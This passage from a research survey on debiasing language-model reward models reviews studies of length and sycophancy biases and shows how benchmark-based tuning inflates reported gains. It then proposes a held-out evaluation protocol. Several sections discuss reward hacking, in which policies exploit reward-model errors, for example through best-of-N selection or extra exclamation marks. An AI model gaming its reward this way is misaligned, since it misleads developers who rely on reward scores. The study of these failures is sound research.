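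where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two responses to prompt $x$, and $b$ is the bias label. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so training uses a lower bound for the first and an estimated upper bound for the second.

They chose $\lambda = 1$ from seven values because it gave the highest RewardBench accuracy and a much lower correlation between length and score. They also used RewardBench and RM-Bench to compare two ways of presenting the internal states to the classifier, and adopted the one that did slightly better overall and used less memory. Because these benchmarks helped to choose the design, the scores on them are somewhat optimistic estimates of general accuracy. This doesn't undermine a claim about known biases, since the method already receives a label for each bias.

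In the main result, a language model (the policy) trained with the length-debiased reward model averaged 66.2% on nine capability benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained with a public reward model from the company Skywork.

The sycophancy experiment shows how closely training and testing can match. Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one response in 40% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those cases it was the preferred response. For the test, they added the same sentence to rejected responses. Accuracy on those pairs was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model and 88.6% with a penalty for sycophancy. With penalties for both sycophancy and length, accuracy was 84.4%, so adding the length penalty removed most of the gain.

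Their table of sycophancy results has no entry for the model debiased only against length. That model received no labels for sycophancy, so if it had also done better on the sycophancy test, that would have been some evidence of protection against a bias the penalty did not address.

### Working without a list of biases

He et al. train a language model, the explainer, to describe what a particular reward model rewards. The explainer proposes features that might account for why one response scored higher than another, such as a more polished style. For each feature, another language model adds it to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. If the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, the feature passes, and the explainer is trained to propose more like it. With FsfairX as the reward model, 48% of the features proposed by the best explainer passed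 both tests, compared with 36% of those proposed by GPT-4o.

To find biases, they ran the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept only descriptions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six shortcuts, including padding, restating the user's context and giving precise-looking uncertainty ranges. GPT-4o then rewrote rejected responses to contain these shortcuts, and the reward model was trained on an equal mix of the new pairs and ordinary ones.

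They sensibly compared each reward model with a second copy trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of responses that exploit reward models.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | Half targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

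The method gains an average of 5.7 points over the original models. About two thirds of that gain also appears when training on ordinary pairs, so it comes from extra training and not from targeting the shortcuts. The remaining 2.0 points are the better estimate of what the discovered biases contributed, although the paper does not report the spread between seeds for these models.

For RM-Mistral-7B, the targeted pairs beat ordinary pairs by about 6 points on sycophantic answers and by about 5 points on both off-topic answers and answers with broken reasoning. They did about 3 points worse on surface tricks and slightly worse on style. The gains on off-topic answers and broken reasoning suggest wider protection, because neither closely matches the six shortcuts. The experiment still doesn't fully support the claim about unknown biases, partly because the paper doesn't specify which data were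 used to choose the learning rate and the number of training passes (three), and partly because the explainer received hints about common shortcuts.

Srivastava and colleagues add training pairs instead of searching for biases. Some pairs differ in a quality such as factuality, and others are ties that attach two answers to an unrelated question. The method keeps only those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or that are difficult for it. In their main experiment, RewardBench accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

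The results on reWordBench are more relevant to unknown biases. This benchmark applies 23 changes that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Without training on these changes, the method beat RRM on up to 21 of them. In a repeat experiment where a different language model wrote the added pairs, average reWordBench accuracy was 60.0% for an ordinary reward model, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for the new method.

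Of the five designs, this one comes closest to supporting the unknown-bias claim, but information could still have leaked through the choice of variant. Srivastava and colleagues compared five versions of their added data on RewardBench and reWordBench. The version with unrelated questions, which they use as their main method, did best on RewardBench, while a different version did best on reWordBench. They give a theoretical reason for preferring unrelated questions, so they may not have chosen the version based on the benchmark results. If they did, selection inflated the RewardBench gain somewhat, but it should have inflated the reWordBench gain less, because they did not adopt the version that scored highest there. They also acknowledge that protection against entirely new kinds of bias remains an open empirical question.

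### Estimating the effect of selection from published results

None of the five papers' main experiments were designed to measure selection inflation. But some papers report results for several settings, which is enough to estimate how much selection could add to the reported gains.

The clearest case is Fein and colleagues' work on stated confidence. A reward model should prefer a statement of high confidence when it can tell that an answer is right, and one of low confidence when it can't. They measured how well the confidence statement a reward model preferred correlated with whether the model got the question right. They then removed the directions for low, medium and high confidence at three strengths, and reported all the results.

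| Reward model | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Average | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.160 | 0.019 |

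The other experiments use a strength of $\alpha = 1$. Keeping that default here would lower the average correlation from 0.174 to 0.160, while picking the best strength for each model from this table would raise it to 0.251. The choice of strength therefore determines whether the method appears to help or to do slight harm. The uncertainty in each figure is less than 0.01, so chance explains little of the difference.

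A developer could also choose the strength for each reward model using only results from the other four. They would pick 0.5 every time and reach an average of 0.218, which captures a little over half of the gain from choosing separately for each model. This procedure would still use information about the bias, but no results from the model whose strength is being chosen.

Results on RM-Bench show how much the choice of test can matter. Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with two simple corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. The other uses regression to estimate how scores rise with length, then subtracts that trend. These are the results for FsfairX.

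| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neuron editing | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The regression gains 30 points on Hard and loses 29 on Easy, so its overall accuracy doesn't change. It has largely replaced a preference for the richer style with one for the plainer style, much as the inverted guess did for yes/no questions in VQA-CP. A researcher who selected by Hard accuracy would choose it and report a 30-point gain. On the Normal split, where both responses have the same style, it does slightly worse than no correction.

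The same problem affects training penalties. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose by 16.5 points, but overall accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 70.2%. They reported both settings and kept $\lambda = 1$ for their main experiments, so they did not choose the one with the higher Hard score. Choosing $\lambda$ by Hard accuracy could have raised their main Hard result by far more than the 2 or 3 points that tuning on HANS typically added.

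### Where information can enter

A reward model developer can use test information without looking at a test score, most directly by writing training data with the test's biases in mind. In Li and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the training data, the bias labels and the test all use the same sentence. This is fine in a study of known biases, but it becomes a problem when someone reads a benchmark's description, generates many kinds of "general" robustness data, and then treats the benchmark's biases as unseen.

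The method of He and colleagues shows how hard it is to avoid such hints. Their explainer has no fixed list of biases to choose from, but the prompt used to create its first training labels mentions unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts. They also added two datasets of known reward model weaknesses to the explainer's training data to cover more patterns. These are reasonable ways to build a useful tool, but they mean a gain on those shortcuts is not evidence about a bias nobody had thought of.

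Training data can also overlap with a benchmark's prompts. In a well-known case, Skywork's developers removed pairs that overlapped with RewardBench from their preference data and released the result as version 0.2, which Li and colleagues and He and colleagues both use. This kind of contamination is separate from selection leakage, but it can distort selection too. If a reward model has memorized the answers to some benchmark prompts, its score partly reflects memorization. A strong debiasing penalty may interfere with that memorization and lower the score, so a researcher who tunes on the benchmark would choose a penalty that is too weak. Training the baseline on the same data doesn't fully solve this, because the two methods may not benefit equally from memorized answers.

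Results on public benchmarks influence the choices researchers make in later papers. Shinoda and colleagues chose GRM and FsfairX partly for their high RewardBench scores, so RewardBench had already influenced the experiment before they set aside 500 of its items for tuning, and splitting the benchmark can't undo that. As with HANS, researchers can also pass on information about RewardBench by copying methods or settings that did well on it.

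Reward model research also relies heavily on AI systems to write and judge text. He et al. used GPT-4o to insert a shortcut into a rejected response, then checked in a separate GPT-4o call that the shortcut was there and that the other response was still better. If GPT-4o tends to overlook a certain kind of error, it may both introduce the error and approve the result. The final benchmarks are separate datasets, which limits the effect on the reported accuracies.

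The risk is greater when the same AI system makes the training data and grades the final model. The reward model can then learn the judge's preferences, and the judge will score this as an improvement in quality. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this overlap by using Gemini 2.0 Flash to write their added pairs and GPT-4 to compare the responses that different reward models pick. Different AI systems can still share biases. Shinoda and colleagues note that the AI judges in their evaluation may have biases like those of the models they assess.

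### A policy searches for errors that a benchmark misses

RewardBench and RM-Bench test a reward model on fixed pairs of existing responses. When a policy is trained against the reward model, it generates new responses and learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including responses that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Fixed pairs don't test for this effect.

The simplest case is best-of-$N$ selection, in which a system picks the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. The winner's curse applies to these responses as it does to trained models. If true quality and the reward model's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 20 responses scores 2.6 above the average response, but its true quality is only 1.3 higher. Best-of-$N$ selection favors responses with large positive errors, whereas on a benchmark the errors affect both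 responses in a pair and often cancel.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because the policy itself changes. Li and colleagues give the usual objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize that movement. The penalty slows the search but doesn't distinguish mistaken rewards from correct ones. If debiasing has removed the reward for length, the policy can still earn reward from any remaining error.

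Shinoda and colleagues give a small example of this. They trained Gemma 2 on data labeled with GRM, and the resulting model used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per response on MT-Bench, up from 0.42 before training. Adding a length penalty to GRM made responses shorter but raised the average to 0.66, and length regression raised it to 0.62. With neuron editing, which targets exclamation marks, the average was 0.49. The length corrections did not increase exclamation marks when FsfairX labeled the data, so the effect may be specific to GRM.

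Their results also show that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the policy trained with it performs. In the next table, each reward model labeled data for training Llama 3 8B. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
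| GRM (2B) | 89.0 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| GRM, length penalty | 89.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| GRM, length regression | 88.7 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| GRM, neuron editing | 89.1 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| INF (70B) | 96.6 | 40.6 | 49.6 |

INF is far more accurate on RewardBench than any version of GRM, but GRM with neuron editing produced a policy with higher win rates on both measures. The four versions of GRM are within half a point of one another on RewardBench, yet their policies' adjusted win rates differ by up to 7 points. A researcher who selected among them by RewardBench accuracy would be choosing a policy almost at random.

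Choosing among more responses is a harder test for a reward model. Srivastava and colleagues compared the responses that their reward model and an ordinary one picked from the same policy. With 4 candidates per prompt, their model's choice won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. With 32 candidates, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. The lead grew from 14 points to 23, and they take this as a sign of robustness to rare biases that appear only among many candidates. But the share of ties also fell, from 58% to 33%, and their model won 67% of the comparisons with a winner in both cases. These figures show that their model has an advantage, but not that the advantage grows with more candidates.

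A bias measure should match how the reward model will be used to select responses. Best-of-$N$ selection compares only answers to the same prompt, but Fein and colleagues point out that earlier length corrections target the correlation between length and score across all prompts together. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, so a correction can remove the overall correlation while leaving a preference for length among answers to the same prompt. In their experiments, removing the length direction reduced the correlation within prompts more than length regression did.

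Selecting a reward model by the policy's results is closer to actual use, but it brings in the biases of whatever judges the policy. In the Llama 3 results, the length penalty does better on the adjusted win rate, while neuron editing does better on the raw win rate. The adjusted rate corrects only for length, so choosing a reward model by it again tunes the model with information about length.

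## What can guide the choice of a reward model when the bias is unknown?

To claim that a method works against unknown biases, researchers need a way to choose the debiasing strength and the checkpoint without using information about the test bias. The table compares six options.

| Basis for choosing | What it assumes | Use with reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs | Ordinary accuracy rises with accuracy under the unknown bias | Tried |
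| Strongest debiasing within a set loss of ordinary accuracy | Lost accuracy is a sign of removed bias | Tried as a check on finished models; by analogy for choosing |
| Accuracy on other, known biases | The unknown bias responds to the settings as the known ones do | Tried for known biases; by analogy for unknown ones |
| Resistance to an artificial bias | Models learn artificial and natural biases in the same way | Tried for testing; by analogy for choosing |
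| Accuracy on automatically found hard pairs | Most hard pairs are hard because a bias misleads the model | Tried for filtering training data; by analogy for choosing |
| Results after best-of-$N$ selection or policy training | The search exposes the bias, and the judge doesn't share it | Tried, mostly for testing |

The evidence doesn't show that any of these reliably finds the best reward model for an unknown bias. Ordinary accuracy, with or without an allowance, is the easiest to keep free of leakage. Best-of-$N$ selection on questions with checkable answers comes closest to how developers use reward models.

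### Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs

In-distribution validation doesn't deliberately use information about any bias, but it helps only if candidate reward models that do better on ordinary pairs also do better outside that distribution.

On many image benchmarks, models with higher ordinary accuracy are also more accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 98.4% on satellite photos from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line. If reward models behaved this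 way under unknown biases, ordinary validation would be enough to choose between them.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumors in tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between 50% and 95% on a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this dataset further by retraining only the last layer of each of ten trained networks, using ten seeds and between one and ten epochs. For nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher accuracy on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. They found similar patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

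A study can easily miss this pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all the networks together. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best ordinary accuracy also can't learn whether the others would have done better on other data.

For a reward model, a short calculation shows when the two accuracies move in opposite directions. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary pairs in which the bias favors the right answer. Suppose stronger debiasing costs $c$ points of accuracy on those pairs and gains $g$ points on the rest. Ordinary accuracy then changes by

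$$(1-q)\,g - q\,c$$

so it rises only if $g/c$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$. In the data of Zhao, Cai and colleagues, the longer answer was better in 58% of pairs, which puts the threshold at 1.38. A setting that gains 10 points and costs 5 raises ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points, but one that gains 10 and costs 10 lowers it by 1.6. On a test where the longer answer is always worse, both settings gain 10 points. If the bias favored the right answer in 90% of pairs, the threshold would be 9. Ordinary validation is therefore most likely to reject debiasing when the bias is strongest in the training data.

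Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions. Their proof is for linear classifiers, but annotators' preferences are noisy too.

Two more recent papers question how much the straight line reveals about biases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for large subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full test set but −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of the images. Some of this difference could have been luck, because the search looked for negative correlations, but the researchers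 used separate models for the search and the final test. The subsets varied widely in size, and on PACS the largest one with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the test images.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that would penalize a model for relying on a bias. They derive conditions under which a benchmark can measure such reliance, and under those conditions in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not show a strong positive correlation. If they are right, that correlation is mainly evidence about mild shifts, and someone worried about an unknown bias can't rely on it.

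A researcher can't safely use unlabeled data to get around the problem either. When the straight line holds, the rate at which two models agree on new data can predict their accuracy there. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this prediction fails when a bias is present, with agreement higher than accuracy. This is probably because models with the same bias give the same wrong answers.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller reward models, then tested both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on other preference datasets. For three of their results, the table shows the larger model's lead over the smaller one in percentage points. SEAM uses the larger model's written reasoning to help the smaller one label pairs. ANCHOR,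 their own method, penalizes the larger model when its internal states move far from where they began.

| Method | Training dataset | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Anthropic Harmless | +1.5 | RAIL +0.5 |
| SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.7 | Anthropic Helpful +10.0, UltraFeedback +6.3 |
| ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.3 | UltraFeedback +4.7, Anthropic Helpful −2.6 |

Someone choosing by ordinary validation would reject the SEAM model, which improved most on new data. They would accept the ANCHOR model with no warning that it does worse on Anthropic Helpful. These datasets differ in prompts, annotators and response styles, so the results reflect transfer in general rather than any one bias. They still show that a small gain on ordinary validation can come with either a gain or a loss on other data.

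### A fixed allowance for lost accuracy

The one-point rule from earlier sections assumes that a drop in ordinary accuracy is a sign that bias has been removed. The rule worked tolerably on HANS, where it picked the same value of $\gamma$ as the default, but failed on Colored MNIST, where it would have had to allow a drop of about ten points.

We can try several allowances on the results that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*. They trained BERT on MNLI with product of experts, using bias-only models of different sizes to counter word-overlap bias. The last column shows accuracy on pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't imply it.

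| Bias-only model | MNLI accuracy | Loss | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | | 28.6 |
| Logistic regression | 83.5 | 0.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base | 82.7 | 1.1 | 37.8 |
| BERT-small | 82.0 | 1.8 | 40.7 |
| BERT-medium | 82.0 | 1.8 | 36.8 |
| BERT-mini | 80.7 | 3.1 | 43.0 |
| BERT-tiny | 80.0 | 3.8 | 45.3 |

The candidates here have no natural order of strength, so suppose the rule selects the one with the largest permitted loss. With a one-point allowance, it selects logistic regression, for a gain of 10.3 points. With a two-point allowance, it selects BERT-medium, whose loss is a hundredth of a point larger than BERT-small's, and the gain is only 8.2 points. With a four-point allowance, it selects BERT-tiny, for a gain of 16.7 points. Larger losses tended to go with less reliance on word overlap, which supports the rule, but a larger allowance didn't always give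 a better model. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.9 to 5.5 points.

Fein and colleagues checked whether each edit to a reward model kept its RewardBench 2 accuracy within 5 points of the original. They chose this margin because it matched the spread among the top models on the leaderboard. The edits lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points on average, so they passed easily. A 5-point allowance would be very loose as a rule for choosing a strength, because the leading reward model could lose that much and fall to about fifth place.

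A researcher can also fix the strength directly by deciding how large a shift to prepare for. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains reward models to do well on every distribution within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the training data. Setting $\rho = 0.2$ allows about a fifth of the probability to move from some examples to others. A researcher could choose $\rho$ from a judgment about deployment, without looking at any test results. However, the paper calls 0.2 optimal because it scored best on RewardBench, where accuracy rose and then fell as $\rho$ increased. Reusing 0.2 as a default would therefore bring information from that benchmark into the choice.

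### Accuracy on other, known biases

A researcher could choose a setting for an unknown bias by testing the candidates on several known biases, such as sycophancy and formatting, and keeping the one that does best on average. This assumes that a setting that works on the known biases will also work on the unknown one. The best evidence for this assumption is the experiment in which Clark and colleagues tuned on biases such as hypothesis wording and then gained 3.4 points on HANS.

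Other results from Zhao and colleagues are less encouraging. In fact checking, a model is supposed to compare a claim with a piece of evidence, but it may learn to answer from the claim alone or from the evidence alone. For each shortcut, the table shows accuracy after debiasing against it, measured on the pairs where that shortcut fails.

| Bias-only model | Claim alone fails | Evidence alone fails |
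|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| Simple neural network | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| BERT-mini | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| BERT-small | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| BERT-medium | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| BERT-base | 89.8 | 93.9 |

A researcher who tuned on the evidence shortcut would choose BERT-tiny and score 86.9% on the claim shortcut, below the 87.7% average of the six bias-only models. One who tuned on the claim shortcut would choose BERT-base, which is the worst of the six on the evidence shortcut. In both cases, a random choice would have done better on average. Both choices still beat no debiasing by at least 4 points, so debiasing helped even on the shortcut that wasn't used for tuning. With only three runs and standard deviations of up to 2.1 points, the exact rankings are uncertain.

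Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a correction for negation words sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS, which doesn't test for bias from negation words. They point out that a researcher usually can't know which biases a future test will contain.

Even a known bias can require opposite corrections in different reward models. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model built on DeBERTa favored wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them. Removing the length direction cut the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A length penalty chosen using the DeBERTa model would make the Skywork model's bias worse.

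They also divide biases into two kinds. Length, expressed uncertainty and answer position respond to the removal of a single direction. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles don't, perhaps because these features overlap with real signs of quality. A strength that works for length may therefore not help in choosing one for a bias like sycophancy. A researcher could include both kinds among the known biases, but the unknown bias might not resemble either kind.

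*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* gives a reason not to choose the candidate whose internal states contain the least information about known biases. In one comparison, the model that relied less on word overlap had more readily available information about it in its internal states. After ordinary training on MNLI, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether a pair had full word overlap 88.8% of the time, and the model was right on 38.9% of the HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic fails. After training with one form of debiased focal loss, those figures were 93.6% and 75.3%.

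### Artificial biases

A researcher can also create a bias by adding a meaningless pattern to the chosen responses in the training data, then keep the setting that produces the model least influenced by the pattern. This uses no information about natural biases, and the researcher can make as many test pairs as needed. The method assumes that a setting that stops a model from learning the artificial pattern will also stop it from learning a natural bias.

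*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to build such data for language models. In one, only the right answers contain something irrelevant, such as a date. In the other, the training data cover only a narrow part of the task, a gap that inserting words can't reproduce. For instance, if the answers to all the arithmetic problems lie between 1 and 5, a model may learn to guess within that range.

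Researchers have used artificial patterns to test reward model methods, but in the work discussed here they did not use them to choose settings for other biases. Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to training pairs, but they gave their method labels for it. To use such a sentence to choose settings, a researcher would have to withhold the labels from the method and test the chosen setting on a different, natural bias.

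The main risk is that the artificial pattern is too easy to detect or too predictive. A date that appears in every right answer and no wrong one is a perfect cue. Length and lists predict annotators' choices much less reliably, so a setting strong enough to overcome the date could overcorrect for length and lists. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the pattern a win rate similar to that of length or lists, and by using several patterns, including some spread across the whole response. They can't easily create a pattern that, like length, people sometimes have good reason to prefer.

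### Hard pairs found automatically

Self-debiasing uses a weak model to separate training examples that fit a bias from those that contradict it. Without identifying the bias, a researcher could split the validation data the same way and choose the candidate reward model that does best on the contradicting examples.

Zhao and colleagues propose a version of this. They split the development set into "easy" and "challenge" parts and choose the bias-only model by its accuracy on the challenge part. But for MNLI they build the challenge part from known biases, by collecting pairs with full word overlap whose label isn't "entailment". Their result on HANS, 70.6% against 63.1% for plain BERT, therefore relies on knowing the bias in advance. Their fact-checking split is closer to automatic because it uses a model that sees only the claim or only the evidence, but someone still has to decide what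 to hide from that model.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, compare three ways of finding hard examples without a list of biases.

1. Train a small model and flag the examples whose correct label gets a low average probability during training.
2. Do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis.
3. Group examples that the model represents similarly, and flag those whose label is uncommon in their group.

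They built harder benchmarks from these subsets by removing the flagged examples from the training data and keeping only flagged examples in the test data. The table shows the MNLI accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a stronger variant of BERT.

| Test examples | Full training data | Flagged examples removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability during training | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Low probability from the hypothesis alone | 79.7 | 68.2 |
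| Uncommon label in the group | 71.9 | 50.5 |

The subset of uncommon labels has an advantage over HANS as a selection test. On HANS, the model trained on the full data was right on 99.8% of entailed pairs and 56.5% of the rest, so a candidate can improve its score by answering "entailment" less often. On the subset, the model made many errors on all three labels, so a candidate has less to gain from merely giving one label less often.

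Reif and Schwartz didn't use the subsets to choose debiasing settings. They tested self-debiasing on their hardest split, but it raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 50.7% on MNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% on duplicate questions. The same method had gained 5 to 8 points on HANS. The smaller gains make sense because this split's training data lacks many of the examples that self-debiasing relies on. A researcher who wants a selection signal should leave the training data unchanged and use the flagged examples only for validation.

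Examples can be hard for reasons other than a misleading bias. Salaudeen and colleagues found that on the most often misclassified images, shifted accuracy had almost no relationship with ordinary accuracy, unlike on the subsets from their search. Mislabeled examples are one likely reason, and they could be a serious problem in preference data. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random, and a weak reward model prefers the better response in 80% of pairs. The model and the labels then disagree on 32% of pairs, and in half of those the label is wrong. On this hard subset, a perfect reward model would score 50%, while one that always reversed the weak model's choice would score 100%. Selecting a reward model by its accuracy on the subset could therefore favor inversion, as happened on VQA-CP. Having several people relabel the pairs in the subset would help.

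Hard subsets are also small. Reif and Schwartz's contained 13% to 21% of the original test data. The same share of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts would be about 240 to 390, and a score near 70% on 300 pairs has a standard error of 2.6 points.

This approach to selection applies to reward models mostly by analogy. Srivastava and colleagues kept the added pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or had difficulty with, but used them for training rather than for model selection. The closest equivalent of a hypothesis-only model would be a reward model that is given the responses without the prompt. It could reveal a preference for lists or long answers, but not a tendency to agree with the user, which depends on the prompt.

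### Results after best-of-$N$ selection or policy training

All the signals so far use fixed pairs of responses. A researcher can instead judge the responses that each candidate reward model picks from a large pool, or the responses of a policy trained against it. This can expose a bias that nobody tested for, but only if the bias makes the responses worse in a way the judge can see.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's prompts and responses differ substantially from those the reward model scores during policy training.

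Malik and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with their performance in best-of-$N$ sampling and in reinforcement learning. Accuracy correlated strongly with best-of-$N$ performance, but it was only a helpful signal for reinforcement learning, because the best reward model depended on the training set-up. Policies could do significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. A reward model chosen by training one policy may therefore be a good choice only for similar policies.

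Best-of-$N$ selection takes much less compute, since every candidate reward model can score the same pool of responses. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers to each grade-school math problem in a set, where a program can check the final answer. Removing the length direction cut the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same problem from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. This small gain shows that a reward model can have a bias that hardly affects whether its chosen answer is correct, in which case choosing a reward model by correctness does little to avoid the bias. The winner's curse could also produce a larger difference than this on a test of 1,000 problems.

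People can judge responses to open-ended requests, but if they share a bias, choosing a reward model by their verdicts will keep it. AI judges have the same problem. Checkable answers avoid it because length alone can't make a wrong answer correct, so they complement human judgments well where a task allows both.

### Should a developer ignore a bias they know about?

One might object that blind selection ignores useful information. If a developer knows that reward models favor length and has pairs that show how much, it seems unreasonable to choose a debiasing strength without looking at those pairs.

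The objection is right about deployment. A developer should use every known bias to choose the model, and may also train against those biases directly. Ignoring them would make the experiment cleaner but give users a worse model.

But a test for length bias can then support only a claim about protection against a bias used in tuning. To claim protection against unknown biases, the developer needs to test the model on something that influenced neither training nor selection.

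The same method can serve both goals. A developer can hide one known bias family at a time, run the full selection procedure on the others, and test the selected model on the hidden family. They can then run the procedure with every family included and deploy the model it selects. The hidden-family scores estimate how well the procedure handles a bias it wasn't given, to the extent that the next unknown bias resembles the ones already found.

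## How should an experiment be laid out so that its reported gain is honest?

Hiding one bias family (a group of related biases) while tuning on the others can provide evidence that a method works against unknown biases, but only if no information about the hidden family influences the final model. Ordinary habits, such as adding a few more runs after a disappointing result, can leak that information, so researchers have to set the rules before seeing any results.

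### A protocol in six steps

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a debiased reward model with an ordinary one and has test pairs for six bias families: length, formatting, jargon, sycophancy, expressed confidence and answer position.

1. Divide the families into development families and final families before training anything. Keep closely related biases together. Bullet points and bold text often appear in the same answers, so tuning on one reveals something about the other. Keep the final families out of the training data too, including any prompts used to generate it.
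2. Write down the selection rule and date it. List the variants of the method, the range of every setting, the number of trials, the stopping point and the score that decides the winner. If the rule allows some loss of ordinary accuracy, state how much. Specify the statistical analysis as well.
3. Give the baseline the same number of trials, with a sensible range for its own settings, and apply the same rule to it.
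4. Choose the settings for both models using only ordinary pairs and the development families.
5. Train the chosen settings again with new random seeds, then score these models on the final families once. If the researcher changes anything after seeing the scores, the final families become development families, and a new claim needs new final families.
6. Report the result for every final family and every seed, along with the same models' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

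How the researcher divides the bias families determines what a good result can show. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The share of comparisons in which the models favored the answer with more jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9% on average. All three biases were in the training data, so the result supports a claim about known biases. With the same material, a researcher could train against length and jargon and keep vagueness for the final test.

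Reporting every family matters because a method can help with some biases and make others worse. Shinoda and colleagues scored their edited reward models on pairs where a given bias doesn't point to the right answer. Accuracy improved for length, word overlap and exclamation marks but fell for paragraphs, a loss they would have missed if they had tested only the first three.

Ordinary accuracy needs a suitable test too, because "no significant drop" may only mean that the test had too little data to detect one. For their 5-point check, Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which determines whether the data rule out a drop larger than a stated margin. The researcher should write down the margin in step 2.

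### Rotating the final family

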